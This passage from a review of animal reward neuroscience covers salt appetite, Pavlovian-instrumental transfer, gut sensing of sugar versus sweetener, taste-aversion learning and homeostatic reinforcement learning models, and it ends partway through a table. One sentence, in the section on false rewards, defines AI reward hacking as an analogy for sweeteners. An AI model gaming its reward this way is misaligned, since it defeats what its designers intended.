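Byrnes argues that the rats can't have been using any form of reinforcement learning that learns what is rewarding only from past rewards. Adam Gleave replied that a planner could solve the problem if it were able to work out the reward for a situation it had never been in. It would predict that salt was coming, work out what salt is worth to an animal that needs it, and act. Byrnes accepted this and narrowed his claim, but he doubts that brains work that way. The true reward depends on hormones, pain receptors and circuits of millions of neurons, and he thinks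 a brain couldn't realistically simulate all of this for an imagined situation.

Byrnes prefers the explanation that one part of the brain receives signals from the salt taste buds and learns which patterns of activity in the cortex tend to come just before them. It can then signal "salt" when those patterns appear, whether the cause is a lever, a place or a memory. An innate circuit combines this signal with the body's sodium level and issues a reward if the rat needs salt, without needing any information about levers.

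A commenter, adamShimi, pointed out that if merely thinking about salt brings a reward, the reward could reinforce whatever the rat does next, even if it doesn't lead to salt. Byrnes agreed and changed the proposal so that the rat gets a positive signal when it starts to expect salt and a negative one if it stops expecting it. Byrnes had also originally written that pressing the lever caused the squirt, which Kent Berridge corrected. Byrnes later concluded that the innate circuit was in effect encouraging whatever the rat was attending to, which happened to be the lever, so approaching the lever wasn't really a plan to get salt.

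Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to a different claim, that the genome had installed the goal of seeking salt when deprived of it. He argued that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced animals that have no concept of it, and whose complicated internal machinery happens to make salt attractive. Byrnes replied that he was comparing the genome to a programmer who writes the innate circuits, not evolution to a training process.

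Byrnes has since marked the essay as deprecated and recommends his 2024 account, which also covers incentive learning. It distinguishes a general prediction of how well things are going from many narrower predictions of bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling sick. The general prediction extends to distant outcomes, but the rat has to learn it from experience. The narrower predictions let innate circuits respond to a new need immediately, but they fade within seconds or when the rat is distracted. So a lever that comes right before salt gets a new value at once, while a lever several steps away from food keeps its old one.

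Byrnes illustrates this with a story Dickinson tells about himself. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close enough to see it. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes conceded that he had oversimplified. Once Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, even the distant prospect of eating it would probably have nauseated him, so some of the narrower predictions must also respond to distant prospects, at least in people.

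This account explains the flap better than a strict division between cues and actions does. But much of the evidence that the narrower predictions fade so fast comes from the same experiments the account is meant to explain. Byrnes also accepts that predictions about salt may differ from those about sugar water in other ways, such as how easily a rat learns them, and that this could explain some of the contrast.

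## Do cues call up one outcome or a general urge?

A cue for salt seems to have given Dickinson and Nicholas's rats a general urge to press, whatever the lever had delivered. But a cue could also remind a rat of one particular food, and so of the lever that earns it. Psychologists distinguish these effects with Pavlovian-instrumental transfer (PIT), which measures how a cue changes an action that the animal learned separately from the cue.

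### A cue that matches no lever

The procedure has three stages. The experimenter plays sounds to a hungry rat while the levers are out of reach, and delivers a particular food during each sound. In separate sessions without sounds, which some laboratories run first, the rat learns to press two levers that earn different foods. Finally, the experimenter makes the levers available without food, as in a devaluation test, and plays the sounds at intervals.

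Suppose a tone came with pellets and the left lever earned pellets. The rat has never heard the tone while pressing a lever, so it can't have learned to press left when the tone plays. If the tone makes it press the left lever more but not the right, the pellets must be the link between the tone and the left lever. This effect is called specific transfer. A cached value for each sound can't produce it, because a tone for pellets and a noise for sucrose that are both worth 10 should have the same effect on both levers.

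Experimenters usually let the rat press for several minutes before the first sound. By then its pressing has fallen to a low rate, which makes any increase easier to see.

General transfer is an increase in pressing that doesn't depend on which food the lever earns. To measure both kinds in the same rat, Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, added a third sound. It came with a food that neither lever earned, so it couldn't remind the rat of either one. With one possible assignment of sounds and foods, a normal rat should behave like this:

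| Sound | Food that came with it | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sucrose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Pellets | More pressing | Little change |
| Noise | Sucrose | Little change | More pressing |
| Clicker | Polycose, a carbohydrate | More pressing | More pressing |

The tone has surprisingly little effect on the right lever. It predicts food as well as the clicker does, so we might expect it to create the same general urge, with an extra push toward the left lever. Corbit and Balleine suggest that recalling pellets brings the pellet lever to mind and also suppresses other actions, though they say this second effect is poorly understood. If they are right, specific transfer is more than a general urge directed at one lever.

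### Damage to two parts of the amygdala

Corbit and Balleine wanted to resolve a disagreement. Some researchers had found that damage to the basolateral amygdala abolished transfer. Others had found that this damage made no difference, but that damage to the neighbouring central nucleus affected transfer. But the first group had tested rats with two levers and two foods, while the second had used one lever and one cue, a design more likely to produce general transfer.

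The experimenters operated on 36 rats before any training. Twelve had damage to the basolateral amygdala, 12 had damage to the central nucleus, and 12 had sham surgery, in which they lowered a needle into the brain but injected no toxin. They later dropped two rats from each damaged group because the damage was on only one side. All three groups learned about equally well to press the levers and to visit the food tray during the sounds.

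| Group | Rats | Presses per minute with no sound | Specific transfer? | General transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | 12 | 2.51 | Yes | Yes |
| Basolateral damage | 10 | 3.06 | No | Yes |
| Central damage | 10 | 3.55 | Yes | No |

The rates without a sound didn't differ significantly, so the damage seems to have changed how the rats responded to the sounds and not how much they pressed in general. (The paper describes the difference in general transfer between the sham and central groups as significant but gives it as p < 0.38, which is probably a misprint.)

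This pattern is called a double dissociation, and it is stronger evidence than either half alone. If specific transfer were a more easily disrupted form of general transfer, any damage to the amygdala should have weakened specific transfer first, but the rats with damage to the central nucleus lost only general transfer. *The General and Outcome-Specific Forms of Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (Corbit and Balleine, 2011) reports a similar division in the nucleus accumbens, where the core matters for general transfer and the shell for specific transfer.

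In the 2005 paper's other experiment, 20 rats with basolateral damage were insensitive to devaluation, as in other lesion studies, although they ate less of the food they had just filled up on. When the levers delivered food again, the rats came to prefer the lever for the other food by the end of a ten-minute session, as a rat with only cached values would.

The sounds didn't make these 20 rats press either lever more, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that the damage only stopped them from recalling which food was coming. If that were its only effect, both sounds should still have given them a general urge, as the third sound did for the damaged rats in the first experiment.

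Lesion evidence also has limits. Because these rats had the damage throughout training and testing, the experiment can't show whether the basolateral amygdala helps to form memories of which food follows a sound, to use those memories, or both. Other researchers have abolished specific transfer by damaging the area after training, which shows that rats need it to use the memories but leaves open whether they need it to form them. Normal behaviour after a lesion also doesn't prove that the missing tissue had no role, because the animal may be using a different strategy. And the rats with central damage weren't quite normal on specific transfer, since their effect was smaller than the sham group's in both experiments.

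### Forming a memory of which food is coming

Experimenters can get around the timing problem by silencing neurons for a few seconds at a time. They give the neurons a light-sensitive protein and shine light on them through an optical fibre. Sias, Morse and colleagues (2021), in *A bidirectional corticoamygdala circuit*, silenced the basolateral amygdala of nine rats as food arrived during the sounds, but not during the transfer test. The rats still learned to visit the food port when they heard the sounds. But in the test, the sounds influenced their choice of lever less than in ten control rats. Silencing the same neurons when no food arrived had no such effect. So the basolateral amygdala helps form the memory at the time the rat gets the food.

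Sias and colleagues also recorded from the area in 11 other rats. The neurons responded when a sound started and when the rat collected its food. They responded even to the first few sounds, before the rats could have learned what the sounds meant. But in six rats that never got food with the sounds, the response to the sounds faded over several days, so the early response was probably a reaction to novelty.

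The basolateral amygdala does this together with the lateral orbitofrontal cortex. Rats need the pathway from the cortex to the amygdala to form the memory, and the pathway back to use it. An experiment that combined silencing the first pathway during learning with silencing the second during the test indicated that the two work as a single circuit.

Sias, Jafar and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine projections to the basolateral amygdala*, silenced the connections from midbrain dopamine neurons to the basolateral amygdala for three seconds each time food arrived. In the later test, each sound increased control rats' presses only on the lever for the matching food. The rats with silenced connections pressed both levers more, and the increase on the lever for the wrong food was significant. These rats had learned that the sounds predicted food, but not which food each sound predicted.

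These rats lost the specific effect but kept a general one in response to the same sounds, so they fit the idea of two kinds of transfer better than the 20 rats with basolateral damage did. In a devaluation test that used illness, control rats went to the food port less when they heard the sound that predicted the devalued food. Rats with silenced connections kept going to the port, even though they refused the food itself.

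The researchers then did the reverse and added dopamine activity where learning would normally fail. If a light already predicts sucrose, a rat learns little about a sound that comes on at the same time, an effect called blocking. The blocked rats pressed both levers more when they heard the sounds, much like the rats with silenced connections. Stimulating the dopamine connections when the food arrived was enough to make rats learn which food went with which sound.

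Dopamine could signal when the amygdala should store a memory, while other inputs supply the taste. A reward prediction error could then help a rat remember whether it had tasted sucrose or pellets, which it would not obviously do alone. The recordings are compatible with this, since dopamine in the amygdala also rose when the experimenters blew a mildly unpleasant puff of air at the rat's face.

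More recent work suggests that the brain doesn't entirely separate general and specific expectations. *Contribution of rat insular cortex to stimulus-guided action* (Tensaouti, Morel and Parkes, 2025) notes that neurons in the part of the cortex that processes taste encode both.

The evidence from people is less direct. In 2012, Prévost and colleagues linked activity in the human basolateral amygdala to the use of cues for specific transfer, according to *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making*. This agrees with the results from rats, but a scan shows only that the area is active during the task, not that the task depends on it.

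### The pellet cue after a meal of pellets

If a cue makes a rat press a lever by reminding it of pellets, the cue should presumably have less effect when the rat no longer wants pellets. In 2007, Corbit, Janak and Balleine tested rats that were either hungry or full. The hungry rats showed both general and specific transfer. The full rats showed only specific transfer, and it was much smaller.

In *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, Lingawi and colleagues (2022) measured general transfer by teaching 24 rats that a sound predicted one kind of pellet and that pressing a lever earned another. Just before the test, eight rats spent an hour eating the pellets the sound predicted, eight ate a third kind not used in training, and eight had no meal. Only the rats that had no meal pressed more when they heard the sound. Even the unrelated pellets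 removed the effect, so being full seems to be enough to remove it. The full rats still went to the food tray when they heard the sound, so they hadn't forgotten what it meant.

In the test of specific transfer, 16 rats first ate both of the foods they had worked for, and another 16 ate only one. In both groups, the sounds still made the rats favour the matching lever. In the second group, even the sound for the food they had just eaten did this, though less strongly than the other sound. The meal had clearly made the rats want that food less, because they pressed its lever much less when no sound was playing.

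*Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats* (Sommer, Münster and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result in 23 rats. The preference for the matching lever had an effect size of 0.67 without a meal and 0.52 after one, where 0.5 counts as large. A day of unlimited chow, or a drug that blocks the hunger hormone ghrelin, also weakened specific transfer but did not eliminate it.

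But Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, found the opposite. After their rats filled up on one food, the sound for that food no longer led them to favour its lever, while the sound for the other food still did. Panayi and Killcross had let the rats press for ten minutes before playing any sounds, so that both levers started from similar rates. They repeated the experiment with one lever at a time, in case the two levers had been competing, and got the same result.

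They also question the other two teams' findings. In Lingawi and colleagues' data, the sound for the unwanted food reduced pressing on the wrong lever but didn't increase it on the right one. In Sommer and colleagues' data, the sound for the unwanted food had a significant specific effect, but the sound for the food the rats still wanted did not, which is hard to explain with any theory.

Even so, Panayi and Killcross don't conclude that specific transfer depends on how much the rat wants the food. They think that tasting sucrose for an hour temporarily makes it harder for a sound to bring the taste to mind. Their main reason is that specific transfer survives when experimenters devalue a food by pairing it with illness, as Rescorla found in 1994 and Holland in 2004. Illness makes the food unpleasant without the rat spending an hour tasting it.

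The illness experiments are therefore probably the best evidence that a cue can make a rat press a lever for food it doesn't want, but they aren't conclusive. Lingawi and colleagues note that aversions seem to reduce lever pressing less than meals do, so the rats may have wanted the food more than the experimenters intended.

Results from people are also mixed. Lingawi and colleagues list eight papers in which specific transfer didn't depend on the outcome's value and five in which it did, and two papers are on both lists. They knew of no study that had tested whether general transfer in people depends on value.

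If specific transfer persists in people who are full, an advertisement for pizza could affect what they order even when they have had enough of it. *When cues take the wheel*, a 2026 review of cues in addiction and binge eating, takes the animal results to mean that cues for a particular food can bias behaviour when the body has little need for it. But Sommer and colleagues point out that their full rats pressed much less overall, which would limit how much extra food a cue could make an animal eat.

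### Where multiplying by drive goes wrong

A drive model can explain general transfer fairly easily. Suppose each sound has one cached value, which the brain multiplies by hunger. A full rat then gets no urge from the sound, whichever food it filled up on, which is what Lingawi and colleagues found. General transfer should survive an aversion to the food, because the aversion changes neither the rat's hunger nor the sound's cached value. Holland reported this result in 2004. Lingawi and colleagues think it conflicts with their own and attribute the difference to aversion being a weaker treatment, but the two results may be compatible if general transfer depends on hunger and not on the particular food.

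A general urge is close to Hull's idea of drive, though it isn't necessarily a single drive for every need. In these experiments, the cue and the lever usually both lead to food, so "general" may only mean "for any food".

Specific transfer is harder to explain. It shows that the rat has a separate record for each food, which ought to suit a model with a vector reward. But in such a model, the record affects behaviour only after the brain has multiplied it by how much the animal currently wants that food. For the pellet lever, the model with a hunger weight and a factor for each food gives

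$$V = h\,s_{\text{pellet}}V_{\text{pellet}}$$

Suppose the tone makes pellets seem more likely and so raises V<sub>pellet</sub> from 1 to 1.5, with a hunger weight h of 10:

| State of the rat | s for pellets | Lever's value without the tone | Lever's value with the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants pellets | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Partly tired of pellets | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Indifferent to pellets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
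| Averse to pellets | −0.5 | −5 | −7.5 |

In the second row, the tone still helps, but less than before. So the smaller effect that Lingawi and colleagues and Sommer and colleagues found after a meal doesn't refute the model, since the meal may not have reduced the factor to 0. The last two rows are harder for the model, which predicts that the tone will do nothing for a rat that is indifferent to pellets and will drive an averse rat away from the lever. If a rat that truly dislikes pellets still presses the pellet lever more when it hears the tone, the brain can't always be multiplying the identity of a food by its current value.

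The tone may instead work in two steps. In a model that Balleine and Ostlund proposed in 2007, the tone reminds the rat of what pellets are like, and this reminds it of the lever that earned them. Neither step depends on whether the rat wants pellets. The pellets' value separately affects how readily and vigorously the rat acts. The model therefore predicts that a meal should reduce specific transfer without eliminating it. But if a worthless food stopped the rat from acting on the cue at all, the model's predictions would be much like those of multiplication. The clearest test would be to make a food so aversive that rats reliably refuse it, check that they avoid its lever when no sound is playing, and then see whether they return to the lever when the food's sound plays.

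Some evidence suggests that the brain could keep the two steps apart. *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* proposes that the pathway from the basolateral amygdala to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex represents which food is coming, while a largely separate pathway to the medial orbitofrontal cortex helps the animal work out what that food is worth. The review also suggests that animals use a cue to infer which reward is more likely to be available. That would give a rat good reason to press the matching lever if it wanted the food, but it doesn't explain why a rat would press for food it didn't want.

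## How does the brain check that food is really food?

In the experiments described so far, a pellet has counted as a reward as soon as the rat tasted it. But an animal benefits from the sugar, fat or water that its body absorbs, which takes minutes or hours. Taste is useful because it arrives immediately and usually predicts what the food contains. Some mathematical models of need use taste to estimate the nutrients to come. But the prediction can be wrong. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, so an animal that learned from taste alone would have no reason to choose sugar over saccharin, even when starving.

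Sweetness without calories can also activate the circuits that limit eating. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* (2023) describes brainstem neurons that responded in time with a mouse's licks of glucose. They responded about as strongly to licks of sucralose, a sweetener without calories, but not to sucralose put directly into the stomach. In mice with very little sense of taste, the average response to drinking glucose was 0.6 standard deviations above baseline, compared with 3.8 in normal mice. So these neurons react to the taste of a meal before the gut has had much time to process it.

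### Telling sugar from sweetener

In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues tested whether sugar is rewarding without its taste, using mice that lacked Trpm5, a protein that taste cells need to signal sweetness. According to *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of how dopamine neurons respond to bodily needs, such mice still come to prefer sucrose, though more slowly than usual, but not sweeteners. They must learn the difference from something that happens after they swallow.

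Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, offered nine normal mice bottles of glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at about equally attractive concentrations. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates, but by 48 hours they drank almost only glucose. Seven mice without Trpm5 and five without the sweet taste receptor also switched to sugar.

The researchers' other results suggest that the gut detects something more specific than calories. They tested several sugars, including MDG, a modified form of glucose that the body can't use for energy.

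| Sugar | Provides energy? | Does the gut's glucose transporter carry it? | Do mice come to prefer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fructose | Yes | No | No |
| Mannose | Yes | No | No |

The transporter, SGLT-1, moves glucose from the gut into the cells that line it. The pattern suggests that the gut detects certain molecules that usually come with energy, so this signal is also a proxy, though a better one than sweetness.

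Fat has a similar effect. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice initially preferred acesulfame K to a fat emulsion, but within 48 hours they drank almost exclusively from the fat bottle. They also switched to fat when the alternative was sugar with the same number of calories, so calories can't explain that preference either.

### From the gut to the brain

The vagus nerve carries signals from the gut to the brainstem. Tan and colleagues put glucose directly into the intestines of eight mice and found about 200 vagal neurons that responded. Fewer than 1% of them also responded to acesulfame K. A ten-second pulse of glucose triggered a response, and a drug that blocks SGLT-1 greatly reduced the response. When the researchers cut the vagus nerves, glucose in the gut no longer activated the brainstem.

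The researchers then silenced the brainstem neurons that sugar activates. Six mice with this change still chose either sweet drink over water, but never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener. In the reverse experiment, eight mice chose between grape and cherry drinks that contained sweetener and no sugar. The researchers laced the less sweet drink with a drug that activated the same group of neurons, and that drink's share of consumption rose from 18% to 61%. In eight mice whose neurons couldn't respond to the drug, it rose only from 19% to 21%.

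A small experiment from 2026 supports the idea that these brainstem cells distinguish sugar from sweetener. *High-Sugar Consumption Induces Anxiety-Like Behavior via Activating the Glutamatergic Neurons* reports an average of 336 active neurons in mice that drank glucose for two weeks, compared with 128 in mice that drank the sweetener acesulfame K and 93 in mice that drank water. But the analysis overstates the certainty of these results because it treats the 9 to 12 brain slices in each group as separate observations, though they came from only three or four mice.

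In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) traced this preference to cells in the gut lining that connect directly to the vagus nerve. *Learning of food preferences* describes how mice no longer showed a learned preference for sucrose over sucralose when experimenters silenced these cells with light. Exciting the cells made mice drink a sweetener as if it contained calories.

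Signals from the gut can be rewarding even without food. In 2018, Wenfei Han and colleagues used light to stimulate vagal neurons from the upper gut. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors*, a 2026 review, reports that mice worked to have the right-side neurons stimulated and spent more time where this happened. The stimulation also raised dopamine in the dorsal striatum, the upper part of a deep brain structure that helps animals select actions. Stimulating the left side had none of these effects. *The Microbiome and Gut Endocannabinoid System in the Regulation of Stress Responses* describes the route from the right vagus through the brainstem to dopamine neurons in the midbrain.

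It isn't clear that sugar uses this route. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* considers it unlikely, because mice still preferred glucose after surgeons cut the vagus below the diaphragm. *Learning of food preferences* lists several experiments with similar results. Tan and colleagues also found about the same proportion of glucose-sensitive neurons on the left as on the right, though only the right side was rewarding in Han's experiment. But when Tan and colleagues genetically silenced the vagus's sensory neurons, mice did not come to prefer sugar, though the procedure was harsh enough to kill half of them. The vagus may be the usual route but not the only one.

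Another possible route starts after absorption. The portal vein carries glucose from the intestine to the liver, and *Sweet Taste Is Complex* argues that glucose sensors there may matter more than the vagus. Some neurons in the hypothalamus also respond to the glucose around them. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* tested mice that couldn't taste sweetness, some of which also lacked these neurons. The mice had sucrose on one side of the cage one day and sucralose on the other side the next. Two control groups later showed a 70% and a 79% preference for the sucrose side, while mice without the neurons showed 50%, which is chance. One of the two differences from the controls was not statistically significant.

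### Taste and energy in different parts of the striatum

In *Separate Circuitries Encode the Hedonic and Nutritional Values of Sugar*, Tellez, Han and colleagues (2016) separated taste from nutrition by letting mice lick one liquid while a pump put another into their stomachs. They measured dopamine in the dorsal striatum and in the ventral striatum below it, using groups of six to eight mice.

| Taste in the mouth | Liquid in the stomach | Ventral dopamine | Dorsal dopamine |
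|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Sucralose | Rose | No rise |
| Sweet | Glucose | Rose | Rose |
| Sweet and bitter | Glucose | No rise | Rose |
| Sweet | L-glucose | Rose | No rise |

L-glucose is the mirror image of ordinary glucose, and the body can't use it for energy. Tellez and colleagues concluded that dorsal dopamine depends strictly on metabolism. This seems to conflict with the finding that mice like MDG, which also provides no energy. But SGLT-1 hardly carries L-glucose, so a sensor that simply recognised the glucose molecule would produce the same result in this table.

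The researchers also killed the cells that dopamine excites in either the dorsal or the ventral area. The mice then learned that a bitter drink came with glucose in the stomach and a sweet one with sucralose. Eight control mice and seven with ventral damage shifted towards the bitter drink, though both shifts were only just significant (p = 0.036 and 0.045). Seven mice with dorsal damage didn't shift. Stimulating the same kind of cells gave a clearer result. With dorsal stimulation, five mice drank the bitter mixture about as readily as the sweet drink. Ventral stimulation made six other mice drink more of the sweet drink, but bitterness still put them off.

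A single drink can therefore produce at least two reward-related signals in different places, which is closer to a vector reward than to a single number. *Circuit Organization of Sugar Reinforcement* (de Araujo, 2016) proposes that separate groups of dopamine neurons carry the value of taste and the value of nutrition, and that this lets animals put energy ahead of taste. *Combined compared to dissociated oral and intestinal sucrose stimuli induce different brain hedonic processes* reports scans of pigs that fit this idea, in which part of the dorsal striatum became active only when sucrose reached the gut.

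The division isn't strict, since Tellez and colleagues acknowledge that energy can also raise ventral dopamine as long as the taste isn't unpleasant. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* (Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues, 2026) also links the vagus to the dopamine pathway that supplies the ventral striatum. Tellez and colleagues collected dopamine over ten minutes at a time, so their measurements can't show whether either area receives its own reward prediction error, which would last less than a second.

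### Stopping before the water arrives

Thirst poses the same timing problem. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ*, describe two small brain areas that trigger thirst when they detect that the body's fluids are too concentrated. If an animal drank until its blood was back to normal, it would drink far too much, because water takes time to reach the blood. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* reports that thirst-related activity in one area of the human brain had disappeared three minutes after people drank their fill.

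The mouth and throat can detect how much an animal has swallowed, but this is a poor guide to how much the drink will dilute its blood. In 2019, Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues found that the mouse gut measures the concentration of its contents and quickly signals this to the brain, partly through the vagus. Salty water quietened thirst neurons at first, just as plain water did, but the effect reversed once the gut had detected the salt. Individual neurons combined information from the mouth, the gut and the blood. Thirst neurons therefore respond first to a fast estimate from the mouth and throat, which signals from the gut correct within minutes, before the drink has had its full effect on the blood.

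### Which flavour caused the illness?

Food poisoning may not begin until hours after a meal. In temporal-difference learning, one standard way to connect an outcome with earlier events is an eligibility trace, a temporary record of each event that fades with time. If the trace keeps a fraction d of its strength each second, an error δ that comes n seconds after an event changes the event's value by

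$$\Delta V = \alpha\, d^{\,n}\, \delta$$

Suppose an animal becomes ill 30 minutes after tasting something. If d is 0.9, the flavour's trace has shrunk to about 10<sup>−82</sup> of its original strength, so the animal learns nothing about the flavour. If d is 0.999, the flavour's trace is still at 17%, but the trace of whatever the animal was doing one minute before the illness is at 94%. Slower decay therefore isn't enough, because the animal would blame the more recent event more than the flavour.

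Yet animals can learn to avoid a new flavour after one illness, even when the illness starts several hours later. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) studied how they do this. Mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, and 30 minutes later the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. Two days later, mice that had been new to the drink avoided it, while mice that had already drunk it safely on four days still preferred it to water.

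The researchers then recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala. In eight mice, 34% of the neurons responded to a new flavour and 11% to water. Nearly all the flavour neurons became less active when the mice stopped drinking, rather than continuing to fire until the illness began. When the researchers later stimulated hindbrain neurons that signal sickness, the flavour neurons became active again, while those that responded to water were much less affected. The next day, the flavour neurons that had reacted most strongly to this stimulation responded more strongly to the flavour than before.

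Lithium chloride reactivated the flavour neurons too. In mice without the sickness neurons, it no longer preferentially reactivated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned less well. So the sickness signal seems to reactivate the brain's record of the recent flavour, which means the flavour neurons don't have to stay active throughout the delay.

Something must still mark the neurons that represent the flavour during the half-hour delay before illness. A new flavour increased the activity of an enzyme called PKA in the central amygdala for tens of seconds, whereas a familiar flavour had little effect. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that PKA starts longer-lasting changes that make the neurons easier to reactivate. These changes would act as an eligibility trace specific to new flavours, so the animal wouldn't associate the illness with everything it had done since the meal. The researchers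 didn't block PKA or prevent only the flavour neurons from reactivating, so neither PKA nor reactivation has been shown to cause the learning. The mice also had only one new flavour, so it is unclear how well the mechanism would identify the harmful food in a varied meal.

*Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (2025) reports that a separate subset of the sickness neurons responds when mice drink something pleasant. Silencing the neurons only while the mice tasted the drink stopped the mice from learning to avoid it after a later illness. Zimmerman and colleagues think nutrients might reactivate flavours much as illness does, which could explain how mice learn which bottle contains sugar, but they haven't tested this.

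### Do the later signals protect against false rewards?

AI researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Sweeteners may hack an animal's reward in a similar way, and the gut may act as a check against this. Tan and colleagues suggest something similar, arguing that sensing sugar in the gut ensures that the signal occurs only once the sugar has reached the place where the body can absorb it. They didn't test whether the circuit evolved to prevent mistakes, though. Their experiments measured which bottle mice drank from and which neurons this depended on.

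Their choice test also can't show whether the sugar became more attractive or the sweetener less so. Suppose both drinks start with a value of 1 and water has a value of 0. If the gut adds 2 to the sugar's value, sugar is worth 3 and sweetener 1. If the gut instead lowers the sweetener's value to 0, sugar is still worth 1. The mice choose sugar in both cases, but they still prefer sweetener to water only in the first. *Parallels and Overlap* notes that animals prefer both sucrose and saccharin to water, and sucrose by more. It therefore seems more likely that the gut raises sugar's value than that it lowers sweetener's, although a strict test would give animals sweetener as their only sweet food for a long time.

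In sham feeding, an animal eats or drinks normally, but the food drains out through a tube in its stomach or gullet. The animal tastes the food but misses most of the effects that usually follow. Rats that sham-drink sugar solution drink for much longer than rats that digest it, so taste alone can sustain drinking, and rats rely on later signals to stop. Sham-drinking rats tend to drink even more over repeated meals. One explanation is that they had learned how filling the drink had been, and drank more as they gradually learned that it no longer filled them.

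Energy-dense food is a different problem because it does contain nutrients. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, normal female mice on a high-fat diet ate 16 kilocalories a day, and 18 when they could also have chocolate. Mice without Trpm5 ate 13 either way and took much less of the chocolate. Taste seems to have encouraged the extra eating, and signals from the gut didn't cancel it out. Trpm5 also has functions outside the mouth, though, so taste may not be the whole explanation. According to a July 2026 review, *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, tasty food sometimes has its strongest effect on animals that are already full.

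The brain can detect a nutrient without detecting a need for it. The mice that learned to prefer glucose in Tan and colleagues' experiment had unlimited food throughout. The later signals can even work against a useful warning. Tellez and colleagues made mice ill after they drank a new sweetener, which gave them an aversion to it. Stimulating the dorsal striatum then got the mice to drink much more of it.

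The later signals can also be faked. MDG fakes the signal in the gut, and stimulating glucose-sensitive neurons in the hypothalamus fakes it in the brain. *Sugar addiction* describes how stimulating these neurons while mice drank sucralose made the mice prefer it to real sugar. Tan and colleagues propose developing sweeteners that, like sugar, activate both the tongue's sweet receptor and the gut's sugar-sensing pathway, in the hope that people would then want less sugar.

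## How do mathematical models turn needs into value?

In the two-lever example, the rat's internal state gave food a weight of 10 and water a weight of 6, but the example didn't explain where those numbers came from. One family of models calculates a single reward from all the animal's needs. Another stores a separate value for each kind of reward and takes the needs into account when the animal chooses.

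### Reward as a step towards the set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the state of the body as a point in a space. Each dimension is something the body regulates, such as glucose, water or temperature, and the set point is the ideal position. An outcome moves the body to a new position, and the reward is how much closer to the set point it gets:

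$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

$$r = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

Here h<sub>i</sub> is the current level of one variable, h<sub>i</sub>* is its set point and K is the outcome's effect on each variable. Keramati and Gutkin call D the drive, but it combines every need, so "distance" is a clearer name. When n and m are both 2, D is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. (The 2014 paper prints 1 for both, but Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the correct values.)

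Suppose a rat is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the set point is √(9 + 16) = 5. Eating a full meal reduces the distance to 4, for a reward of 1. Drinking its fill instead reduces the distance to 3, for a reward of 2. If the rat eats after drinking, the meal reduces the distance from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3.

So the same meal, at the same level of hunger, is worth 1 to a thirsty rat and 3 to a rat that has just drunk. Fixed weights for each drive can't reproduce this, and neither can a food weight that depends only on hunger, because hunger is the same in both cases. An outcome can also affect several needs at once. If the meal is dry and uses up a unit of the thirsty rat's water, its water deficit rises to 5 and the distance doesn't change, so the meal is worth nothing.

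A simple choice between food and water wouldn't reveal this interaction, because the better option is whichever removes more from the sum under the root. Drinking removes 16, and eating removes 9 however thirsty the rat is. Thirst makes the reward for eating smaller, but it doesn't change how a meal ranks against a given drop in another deficit. To detect the interaction, an experimenter would have to set food against something outside the sum, such as effort. If each successive pellet takes more presses, a thirsty rat should give up sooner than one that has drunk, even if the food is moist.

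If drive is the straight-line distance from the set point and food is the rat's only need, a mouthful is equally rewarding to a slightly hungry rat and a starving one. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this with a formula that raises each deficit to the power n, adds the results and takes the mth root, with n larger than m and m larger than 1. With n at 4 and m at 3, one unit of food is worth about 1.8 to a rat that is 3 units short and 2.8 to one that is 10 units short. These settings also make the rat averse to risk, since one large deficit is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. If m were 1, there would be no root, and thirst would have no effect on what food is worth. The interaction between needs therefore depends on the choice of formula, and having a set point isn't enough to produce it.

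### Why later rewards have to count for less

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set point. Each reward is the difference between one distance and the next, so the sum simplifies to

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The rat can't change its starting distance D<sub>0</sub>. As long as γ is below 1, it can therefore get more reward only by reducing the sum of distances on the right. For the hungry and thirsty rat, with γ at 0.9 in the last two columns, the two possible orders give:

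| Order | First reward | Second reward | Total without discounting | Discounted reward | Discounted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat, then drink | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.6 | 4 |
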